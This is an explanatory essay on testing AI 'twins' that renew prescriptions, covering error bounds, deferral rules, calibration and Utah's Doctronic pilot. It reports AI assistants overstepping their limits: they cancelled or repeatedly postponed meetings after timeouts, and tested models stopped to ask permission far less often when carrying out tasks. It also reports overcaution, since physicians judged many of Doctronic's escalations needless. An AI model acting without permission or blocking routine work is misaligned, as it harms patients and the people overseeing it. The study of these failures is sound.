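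In a controlled trial, the practice would randomly assign weekend patients to the twin or the usual service, then compare outcomes such as hospital admissions and missed doses over the next three months. This is the only test on the list that directly shows whether patients do better. It also captures effects that a reviewer of individual decisions would miss, such as the benefit of getting tablets on Saturday instead of going without until Monday.

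Such a trial detects common benefits well but rare harms poorly. Suppose one patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm under the usual service, and the twin doubles that rate. The trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A smaller trial could easily show that patients like the twin and take more of their tablets, but miss the harm.

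Few medical AI systems have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked at every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. They relied on links in public FDA documents, so they may have missed some trials, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

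### Why 98% agreement can be worse than 95%

Easy cases inflate the agreement rate between a twin and a reviewer, which is why researchers use kappa. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are routine and 100 are difficult. A twin that matches the reviewer on all the routine requests but gets 20 of the difficult ones wrong will still score 98%. Most practices will be tempted to rely on this rate because they will not run a trial with 47,000 patients.

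Kappa doesn't account for the fact that the reviewer may make the same mistake as the system, or that some mistakes are much worse than others. In an invented example, two systems decide the same 1,000 requests, and a panel later works out the right answer to each. In five cases, the reviewer overlooks a dangerous drug interaction.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the reviewer, both right | 975 | 950 |
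| Same choice as the reviewer, both renew a dangerous drug | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewer right, system asks for a needless test | 16 | 45 |
| Reviewer right, system renews a dangerous drug | 4 | 0 |
| Reviewer renews a dangerous drug, system stops it | 0 | 5 |
| **Agreement rate** | **98%** | **95%** |
| **Dangerous renewals** | **9** | **0** |

System A has the higher agreement rate, but it makes all nine dangerous renewals. Five of them count as agreement because the reviewer made the same mistake. System B loses five percentage points of agreement, half a point because it is right where the reviewer was wrong and the rest because of needless tests.

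Whether A does more harm than B depends on how much worse a dangerous renewal is than a needless test. If a needless test counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous renewal as w, A's total is 16 + 9w and B's is 45, so A does more harm whenever w is above about 3.2. Kidney failure is obviously more than three times as bad as an unnecessary blood test. With w at 50, A's total is 466, about ten times B's.

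Shared mistakes are most likely when the reviewer and the system have the same background. If the doctor reviews a twin trained on her own decisions, she will approve of her own bad habits. Farzi and colleagues similarly warn that, for patient twins, a simulator tuned on a group of patients and a literature based mostly on that same group don't independently confirm each other. They also recommend that failing any mandatory check should fail the whole claim. For the renewal twin, one mandatory check might be that it never renews a drug when the record lists a dangerous interaction.

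### How many cases are enough?

If serious errors matter most, the practice needs to know how rare they are. Suppose the true rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
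|---|---|
| 78, as in Groningen | 3.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true error rate might be zero, but a system that makes serious errors in 1.2% of cases would also have a 5% chance of passing this test. At that rate, the twin and others like it would make 240 serious errors a year if they handled 20,000 renewals. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the practice needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error, or about 4,700 cases in total if one serious error occurs.

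Most studies are much smaller because they are designed to answer a different question. Tsang and colleagues calculated that they needed 57 patients to distinguish a 90% rate of acceptable plans from an 80% rate. That sample was sensible for their purpose but far too small to find an error that happens once in 1,000 plans.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If she notices only half, the bound after 250 clean cases is about 2.4%, and the practice needs about 6,000 clean cases to lower it to 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those the twin will handle, so 3,000 weekday renewals may be poor evidence of how it will handle requests that arrive on Saturday night.

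### Splitting the cases by drug and patient

The bound applies to the whole mix of cases, but the errors may all be in one part of it. If the 250 clean cases are spread evenly over five drugs, each drug has 50, and the upper bound for any single drug is 5.8%. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for each drug would take about 15,000 cases in total.

Small groups make this much worse. In their second silent trial, Kwong and colleagues checked the kidney model separately for boys and girls. It caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, and the reported confidence interval was 100% to 100%. But a model that misses 39% of such kidneys would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. In the 2018 eye trial, IDx-DR caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, which is reassuring but compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%.

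The practice can seek out rare cases instead of waiting for them to arrive. The eye trial recruited extra participants who were more likely to have the disease. About 32% of them had it, against 19% of the others, and the researchers corrected for this in the results. The practice could test the twin on every old request that involved a risky drug or a patient with kidney disease, or invent such requests. It could also set a different bound for each drug. It could reasonably demand 3,000 clean cases for a blood thinner and accept far fewer for a skin cream.

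Pooling may be justified if one simple rule handles all the drugs, such as "renew if the last test is less than a year old", because evidence about one drug is then partly evidence about the others. It is harder to justify for a language model, which may handle one drug well and confuse another with something with a similar name.

### Validation beyond predictive accuracy

In August 2026, Vallée argued in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* that predictive accuracy is not enough for digital twins of patients that help doctors choose between treatments. A twin may accurately predict how patients do under current practice and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors changed it. For example, a twin that associates aggressive treatment with death will predict well only while doctors reserve that treatment for the sickest patients.

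Vallée therefore wants larger claims about a twin to be backed by more evidence. A twin that only monitors a patient needs accurate predictions and calibrated probabilities. One that compares treatments also needs evidence that it works when treatment practice changes, stays accurate as it updates, and leads to good decisions, and its errors must be weighted by their clinical consequences. These standards come from older fields such as weather forecasting, causal inference and engineering. Vallée is especially worried about models that are confident and wrong, because doctors can allow for uncertainty but may simply follow a precise answer.

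Much of this also applies to professional twins. Errors need to be weighted, as systems A and B show. If the twin's output is "renew, 94%", the doctor should renew in about 94 of 100 such cases, and this should also hold for elderly patients and for each drug. The practice also needs to check for drift, since the doctor may change how she decides while the twin stays the same.

The part of the argument about unseen alternatives applies only partly to a doctor's twin. Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment he didn't get, but we can show a doctor the record of a patient she never saw and ask what she would have decided. Personal fidelity is therefore easier to test than a patient twin's predictions, but competence is not, because when the twin's decision differs from the doctor's, we still don't know how the patient would have done under the other choice. The parts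 of the argument about modelling the body don't apply to a twin that only imitates decisions.

Vallée also proposes a short validation statement to accompany each twin. For the renewal twin, it might say that the practice has tested it on adults taking one of three named blood pressure drugs, using its own records, with 3,000 reviewed renewals and no serious errors. It would add that nobody should use the twin for pregnant patients, changes of dose or patients who joined the practice in the past six months. Such a statement would be even more useful for a delegate than for an adviser, because the software can check some of these limits before it acts. Vallée, however, sees twins as companions for clinicians rather than autonomous decision-makers.

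### Why changes require retesting

Each of these results applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the place where it was tested. The hospital in Groningen upgraded its planning software after 14 months, and the team had to update the model's settings to match. Of the 78 accepted plans, 51 came from the old version and 27 from the new one. The 27 plans alone give an upper bound of 10.5%.

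The maker of IDx-DR ran a new trial when it changed the system's camera. The new camera was cheaper and handheld, took one photograph of each eye instead of two, and covered less of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), the trial took place in 2023 at eight primary care sites, with endpoints registered in advance.

Moving a delegate to a new hospital can matter as much as changing its software. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis model used in more than half of US hospitals. When independent researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. They also cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which agreed with clinicians' decisions only 33% of the time in Denmark and 12% for stomach cancer in China. These low agreement rates may partly reflect different local customs, but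 a hospital still needs to know whether a delegate will decide most cases differently from its staff before switching it on.

When a model changes, the practice can run the old and new versions on the 3,000 cases already reviewed and look only at those where the two differ. If the new version changes 40 decisions, a doctor can review them in an afternoon, and the earlier review still covers the rest. The practice should add some fresh cases, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test will eventually pass it by luck. It should also run this check whenever a supplier updates an underlying language model, which may happen with little notice.

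This shortcut doesn't work for a new hospital, because its patients, forms and drugs are different and nobody has reviewed the twin's decisions about them. The twin should go back to a silent trial there, followed by a period of full review. It is unclear how often organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt or retire AI systems in routine practice.

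## When should the delegate act, ask or wait?

Even a well-tested delegate will meet cases that someone else should decide. The basic rule is to defer when the human's expected loss (the chance of a mistake multiplied by how bad it would be) is lower than the system's. If a system gets 10% of a certain type of case wrong and the human would get 15% wrong, the system should still decide those cases, provided their mistakes are equally bad.

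### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into two parts. A classifier picks an action from the recorded situation x. A rejector, r, decides who acts: r(x) = 0 keeps the case and r(x) = 1 sends it to the expert. Training looks for the pair that minimises the average of:

(loss from the system's action, if r(x) = 0) + (loss from the expert's action, if r(x) = 1)

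If all mistakes are equally bad, this average is lowest when the system defers whenever:

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(system's best action is right | x)

A professional twin doesn't directly provide the right-hand side of the rule. "Renew, 94%" is the chance that the doctor would renew, which may differ from the chance that renewing is right. If we scored the twin only on how well it matches the doctor, she would be right by definition, and the twin would have to send her every request under the rule. A delegate therefore needs an independent standard of what is right, a value for the doctor's time, or preferably both.

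Mozannar and Sontag add a penalty c(x) for each query. In an older version of the problem, from 1970, every deferral carries a fixed penalty c and every mistake a penalty of 1. The system should decide only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for deferring is a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is 95%.

The best action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a needless kidney test again counts as a loss of 1 and a dangerous renewal as a loss of 50. If renewing has a 94% chance of being safe, the expected loss is 0.06 × 50 = 3 for renewing and 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 for asking for the test. The system should ask for the test, even though renewing is probably safe.

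### Why confidence must be calibrated

These calculations work only if the system's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If the system is right in only 90% of the cases where it is 97% confident, its real expected loss is more than three times the calculated figure, and it will decide cases that it should pass to a human.

Language models can be badly calibrated. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, asked small models each question 20 times and measured confidence by the share of matching answers. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers matched, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and an expert review as a loss of 0.25. The smaller model's expected loss on its unanimous answers is 0.32, so an expert who is free should check them.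 A rule that treats unanimity as certainty would never send them for review.

Calibration is also an average over a group of cases, as Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. If renewing is right for 90% of all requests, a system that returns "90%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but we can't use its scores to choose which patients to refer. They prove that a deferral rule minimises errors only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the system is better.

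The twin may be unable to choose the right cases to send to the human when the human has information the twin lacks. Suppose the twin is right for 92% of patients with a certain kind of record. Half of these patients are people the doctor knows well, and she is right for 99% of them. She has never met the other half, and is right for 80% of them. Her average is 89.5%, so the twin keeps all of these cases. If it could tell which patients she knows, it would send her those and keep the rest, and together they would be right 95.5% of the time. The practice could get much of this gain by giving the twin the number of times she has seen each patient.

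### What waiting costs

The rule so far assumes that the expert answers immediately. When she is away, deferring a case also delays it. Suppose the expert is a doctor who errs in 1% of cases, the delegate errs in 3%, a wrong action does 100 units of harm, and each hour of delay does 0.5.

- Acting now costs 0.03 × 100 = 3.
- Waiting two hours costs 0.01 × 100 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the delegate should wait.
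- Waiting eight hours costs 0.01 × 100 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so the delegate should act.

The two options are equal at four hours. In general, the delegate should wait if:

(its error rate − the doctor's error rate) × cost of a wrong action > hourly cost of delay × hours until she returns

The delegate often has more than two options. The table compares four for a case in which the doctor will be away for eight hours. The last column is for a drug that can do irreversible harm, so a wrong action has a loss of 1,000.

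| Option | Expected cost if a mistake costs 100 | Expected cost if a mistake costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | 30 |
| Wait eight hours for the doctor | 5 | 14 |
| Ask a colleague on call, who errs in 2% of cases and answers within an hour | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Supply two days' tablets, then wait for the doctor | 1.9 | 10.9 |

When a mistake would do irreversible harm, waiting is better than acting for any absence shorter than 40 hours. It is also better than asking the colleague, because her higher error rate now outweighs the seven hours she saves. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If the patient has a serious infection, each hour of waiting could easily do enough harm that the delegate should act or call an ambulance.

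Supplying two days' tablets is the best option in both columns. I have assumed that this costs 0.5 and reduces the cost of delay to 0.05 an hour, because the patient is no longer without the drug. This works only if the temporary measure is safe. Two more days of a drug the patient has taken for years will usually be fine, but not if the drug is making him ill.

The colleague's accuracy and availability also change from one weekend to the next. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that both differ between experts and vary with workload and fatigue. A colleague who errs in 2% of cases at noon may err more often at three in the morning.

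Asking the patient is often easier than asking any clinician. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee, and the same test applies to a question for the patient. If asking whether he has had a kidney test elsewhere would reduce the delegate's error rate from 3% to 2%, it would lower the expected loss by 1 unit in exchange for a few minutes' delay.

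Somebody has to decide how much each of these drawbacks matters, and patients may care about more than whether the prescription is right. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Respondents were less willing to delegate health tasks than travel or communication, and many wanted a person to keep the final say even if AI did most of the work.

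### When nobody knows how soon the doctor will reply

Suppose an off-duty doctor has a 50% chance of replying to a message after one hour and a 50% chance of replying after twelve. With the original costs, acting immediately costs 3 and waiting for her reply costs 4.25 on average. Asking her, waiting an hour and then acting if she hasn't replied costs 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.5 on average, less than either.

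Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. They calculate its value by adding up, over every time t at which somebody might decide:

P(decision at t) × (expected quality of the decision − cost of waiting until t)

They developed this method after a simpler one went wrong. Their research group used software assistants that learned from their users' past choices and could reschedule meetings or volunteer users for talks. A second model learned when each user wanted to be asked. At first, an assistant that had asked its user would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the assistants act if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its examples. Another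 cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

When the time limit ran out, the decision went back to an assistant that had asked for help because it wasn't good enough to decide. Scerri and colleagues instead had the assistants plan several steps ahead and consider how bad each mistake would be. The assistants could postpone a meeting to give the user more time, and users could forbid particular actions. Similarly, when the hour runs out, the renewal twin should supply two days' tablets if that is safe, rather than renew the prescription for six months.

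Deferring one case also delays others. Suppose the colleague on call takes ten minutes per request and already has twelve waiting. She will reach a new one after two hours, so asking her comes to 2 + 1 = 3, the same as acting. But asking also makes every later request wait another ten minutes, so acting is better. Saketos and colleagues show that the best policy defers fewer cases as the queue grows. This is sensible for routine requests, but the delegate then acts alone most often on the busiest weekends, so the practice should let dangerous cases skip the queue.

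### Handing over whole categories

In the arrangements discussed so far, the system decides which cases to pass on. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse, where a human decides which cases to hand to the machine. The human and the machine see different features of each case. Cases that look the same to the human form a category, and she must hand over all of a category or none of it. She hands it over if the machine's average loss in that category is lower than her own.

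The best delegate for her may differ from the most accurate stand-alone system. Suppose a doctor can see whether a patient is frail but hasn't seen the kidney test, while the system has the test result but no information on frailty. The four kinds of patient are equally common, and these are the correct doses:

| | Normal kidney test | Poor kidney test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | 40 mg | 20 mg |
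| Frail patient | 0 mg | 0 mg |

The loss is the square of the error in the dose. The doctor always correctly gives frail patients nothing. Her best dose for ordinary patients is 30 mg, which is always off by 10 mg, so her loss on each of them is 100.

The most accurate stand-alone system gives the average of each column, 20 mg or 10 mg. Its loss is 250 for both ordinary and frail patients. The doctor does better with both, so she never uses it, and the average loss over all patients is 50.

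Suppose the designer ignores frail patients and builds a system that gives 40 mg or 20 mg. Its loss is zero for ordinary patients and 1,000 for frail ones. The doctor hands over only the ordinary patients, so the total loss is zero. If the system treated every patient, its average loss would be 500, twice that of the stand-alone system.

In an example from Greenwood and colleagues with four human categories and four machine categories, choosing the right delegate reduces the team's loss from 54.5 to 5.33. They show that this gap can be arbitrarily large, and that a company can make the team's results much worse by designing its delegate to be used as widely as possible.

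To find the best delegate, the designer must choose which categories to leave to the human. If the doctor sees five yes-or-no facts, she has 32 categories, and there are more than four billion ways to divide them. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if either side sees only a few features that the other doesn't, or if the features are independent and the right action is the sum of a part that depends on what the human sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees.

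A practical alternative is to release a system, see which categories people hand over to it, retrain it for those and repeat. In simulations, this process often came close to the best result, but it can get stuck. In the dosing example, the process would never start because the doctor hands nothing to the first version.

The model assumes that a human chooses when to hand over to the machine and knows how well it does in each category. A doctor who is away can't choose case by case, but she can choose categories on Friday, such as "renew for ordinary patients, and leave frail ones to me". But only she knows who is frail. Unless she marks those patients in the record before she leaves, the delegate will give them 40 mg or 20 mg of a drug they shouldn't have.

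### Do AI models stop to ask?

A delegate built on a language model may have to judge for itself whether it has permission to act. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. None are clinical. Each contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses one of four responses:

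- act now
- ask the user for permission
- request a missing fact
- refuse

The renewal twin also needs to distinguish between asking for permission and asking for information. It should ask the doctor "May I renew without a kidney test?" and the patient "Are you taking any other medicines?"

Most of the scenarios come in pairs that are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the action can be undone. For example, moving a generated image to the trash is a reasonable way to tidy a folder, but deleting it permanently may need permission. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority chose to act in 69 and to ask permission in 71.

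Pochampally also gave ten models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Most worryingly, every model stopped to ask less often when doing the tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the tasks didn't show a proposed action or mention permission. Still, a practice shouldn't assume that a model that is cautious when judging proposed actions will be as cautious when prescribing. It should test the twin in a copy of the prescribing system.

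Agreement with people was again a poor guide to whether decisions depended on the features that should matter. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly did not depend on those features.

The three models tested did much better with written rules. When a policy settled the answer, they were right 97.3% to 100% of the time. This is a good reason to write "never renew if the last kidney test is more than a year old" instead of relying on the model to infer what the doctor would want.

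The wording of a question also matters. When the answer was a plain "yes", the models went ahead 97.5% of the time if they had asked only for permission, but 75% of the time if they had also asked for information. A delegate that messages an off-duty doctor should therefore ask her one thing at a time.

The students are a small and unrepresentative group, and newer models may behave differently.

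### Asking an expert only when uncertain

A delegate can also measure its uncertainty directly and ask only when it is high. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a treatment system that does this with five neural networks, each of which estimates the value of every treatment. The system picks the treatment with the highest average estimate. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among the networks, calculated as the standard deviation of the five estimates divided by their average.

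For example, estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a disagreement of 0.07, while estimates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 have a disagreement of 0.32. The system takes the highest disagreement for any treatment, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the case for an expert if the result is above 0.2. It would decide the first case and ask about the second. Separate rules check vital signs and dangerous drug combinations. If the patient's oxygen is critically low, these rules make the system choose a conservative treatment and also ask an expert.

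The system queried the expert on 13.05% of steps, compared with 15.48% for a standard method. This modest reduction is an improvement only if the system makes good decisions on its own. Every method scored a perfect 1.0 for safety, so the test couldn't show whether asking less often made the system more dangerous. "Safety" meant passing the rule-based checks, and a poor choice of treatment could still pass them.

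The patients and the expert were simulated. Each patient had ten recorded features and five possible treatments, and the expert was always available. The system collects uncertain cases and sends them to the expert in batches, which is a reasonable way to gather training data. But a patient who needs a decision tonight can't wait for a batch to fill.

### Confident in an unfamiliar case

All these rules can fail when a system is confident about a case unlike any it has seen. Suppose the renewal twin has learned that the lower a patient's blood pressure, the better the tablets are working and the more likely the doctor is to renew. The lowest systolic pressure in its records is 105. If a patient reports a pressure of 75, the twin may extend the pattern and return "renew, 99.9%". But 75 is dangerously low, and the tablets could lower it further.

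Comparing several models helps only if they disagree. Five networks that learned from the same records may all extend the same pattern. The exam results show that even on ordinary questions, 20 matching answers can be wrong about a third of the time.

Good average calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the twin is 97% confident in its answers to 1,000 requests and gets 970 right, so it is well calibrated. Ten of the requests involve patients who take a new drug that wasn't in its training data, and it gets only six of those right. For each of those ten, the expected cost of acting is 40 rather than 3, so the delegate should wait up to 78 hours for the doctor. But under the rule, it acts if she will be away for more than four hours.

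The delegate may also fail to learn from its mistakes, because it finds out whether it was right only when somebody reviews the case. Suppose it is right in 80% of one kind of case, but is right in all of the first five that the doctor reviews, which has a 33% chance of happening. If it concludes that it is always right, it stops asking and never discovers its error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until there are enough reviews. After five correct answers out of five, for example, a 95% lower bound on accuracy is 55%, so the system would keep asking.

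Their method doesn't protect the patient with a blood pressure of 75, however. It groups cases only by confidence, so his request would join the other "99.9%" cases, most of which were routine and correct. A delegate also needs a check that ignores its confidence. The practice could have the software refer any patient whose drug isn't in the training records or whose measurements fall outside the range those records cover. This would catch the reading of 75 and the new drug, but not a patient whose measurements are each ordinary but have never occurred together in those records.

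## What happened when Utah allowed AI to renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah launched the first state-approved scheme in the US that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. The system, from the telehealth company Doctronic, is not a professional twin, because it applies clinical guidelines rather than copying a named doctor. But it does much the same job as the family doctor's weekend system, and Utah has published a plan to move it from full human review to a stage where no human ever checks most of its prescriptions.

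### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, state officials and the company signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and covers about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

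According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself gives as an example of a medicine for which recent kidney results matter.

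A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves his identity through a verification company and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks the patient why he takes the drug, whether it works, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about his other medicines and whether he has had the recommended blood tests.
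4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a Doctronic physician with a Utah licence.

The system must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician. The system must tell the pharmacist that an AI produced the renewal.

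In Utah, the Saturday patient could probably have used this service. He would have had to answer a question about his kidney test. If he had wrongly said that he had one last spring, Surescripts data would not have revealed the mistake, because it shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed but does not reliably include test results.

Under the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The AI doesn't receive a medical licence. The division also promises not to discipline a physician merely because her name is on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider. Once physicians review renewals only after they are issued, a prescription can therefore go out in the name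 of a physician who hasn't seen it, as it would with the family doctor's twin. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | When a physician reviews the renewal | Rung on the ladder of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before it reaches the pharmacy, in every case | 2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | 3 |
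| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, in 5% to 10% of cases each month | 4 |

The 250 patients in the signed agreement are a total for all the drugs, so phase 1 could have ended with 200 patients on statins and two on a blood thinner, and the blood thinner would have moved to phase 2 with the rest. The state has since changed this condition. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves.

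This is a big improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the new groups follow those classes, phase 1 will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. Even if a group's 250 cases contain no serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate would still be about 1.2%. The new rule also counts each prescription separately, so a patient who renews the same tablets every month counts several times, and the 250 cases may come from far fewer than 250 people.

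The agreement is less clear about what results Doctronic needs. The company must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In later phases, it must also measure escalations by patients and pharmacists, patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement doesn't set a pass mark for any of these measures. The approval rate also doesn't measure safety, because a system that approved every request would score 100%.

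For phase 2, the agreement requires a physician to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. If the 10% figure is right, the pilot would skip rung 3, going from approval of every case to review of a sample.

### The first results

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 urgent telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2%. These figures are weak evidence about renewals, where the patient already has a diagnosis and the question is whether the drug is still suitable. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*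 (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the system went live.

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| What the AI did | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
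|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated (280) | 193 | 87 |

The overall agreement rate was therefore:

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85, or 85%

In more than half of the disagreements, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which is usually the less harmful mistake. The other 65 disagreements matter more. In these, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. In phase 2, all 65 prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy by the time the physician asked for it.

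The state also published a more lenient figure of 97%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first didn't approve, and the 97% counts every renewal that either of them found appropriate. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. Two doctors who each approved a random 70% of requests would score 91% on this measure (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). A strict measure, counting only renewals that both physicians approved, could not be higher than 91%.

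The second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed renewals (six of the nine percentage points). Perhaps the first physicians asked for tests that the patients didn't need, or the second ones were too lenient. We can't tell which without knowing what happened to the patients.

According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be a good result, but disputed cases alone can't establish it. Confirming it would take a blinded second review of a random sample of requests.

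Another reason to treat the results cautiously is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach phase 2. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they and the AI could miss the same stomach ulcer.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither its report nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases behind the percentages. If there were 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94%. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should be more informative than the company's reviews, particularly if the evaluators can see patients' full medical records.

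### Safety so far

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

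In phase 1, a physician could stop any dangerous renewal she noticed, so the lack of incidents is stronger evidence about the whole service than about the AI. The 65 disputed renewals per 1,000 best show what might change when physicians check renewals after they are issued instead of before.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that physicians have judged many of its escalations overcautious. Tuning it could easily make it worse. Of every 280 escalations, the physicians thought 193 were right, and the AI would have to approve more of the other 87 without approving any of the 193. The tuned version should also repeat at least part of phase 1. The state says it is in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

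There was also little evidence of benefit after three months. The office had heard from people who liked using the service at any hour and in several languages, but it had scheduled most measurements of outcomes for later phases. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of this problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. Faster renewals can't reduce the cost or help patients who have tablets at home and forget to take them, so the system could probably prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths a year.

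### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 to recommend that it suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

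Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners. These are on the drug list, and they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding. Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, and invited it to examine the results and comment on future proposals.

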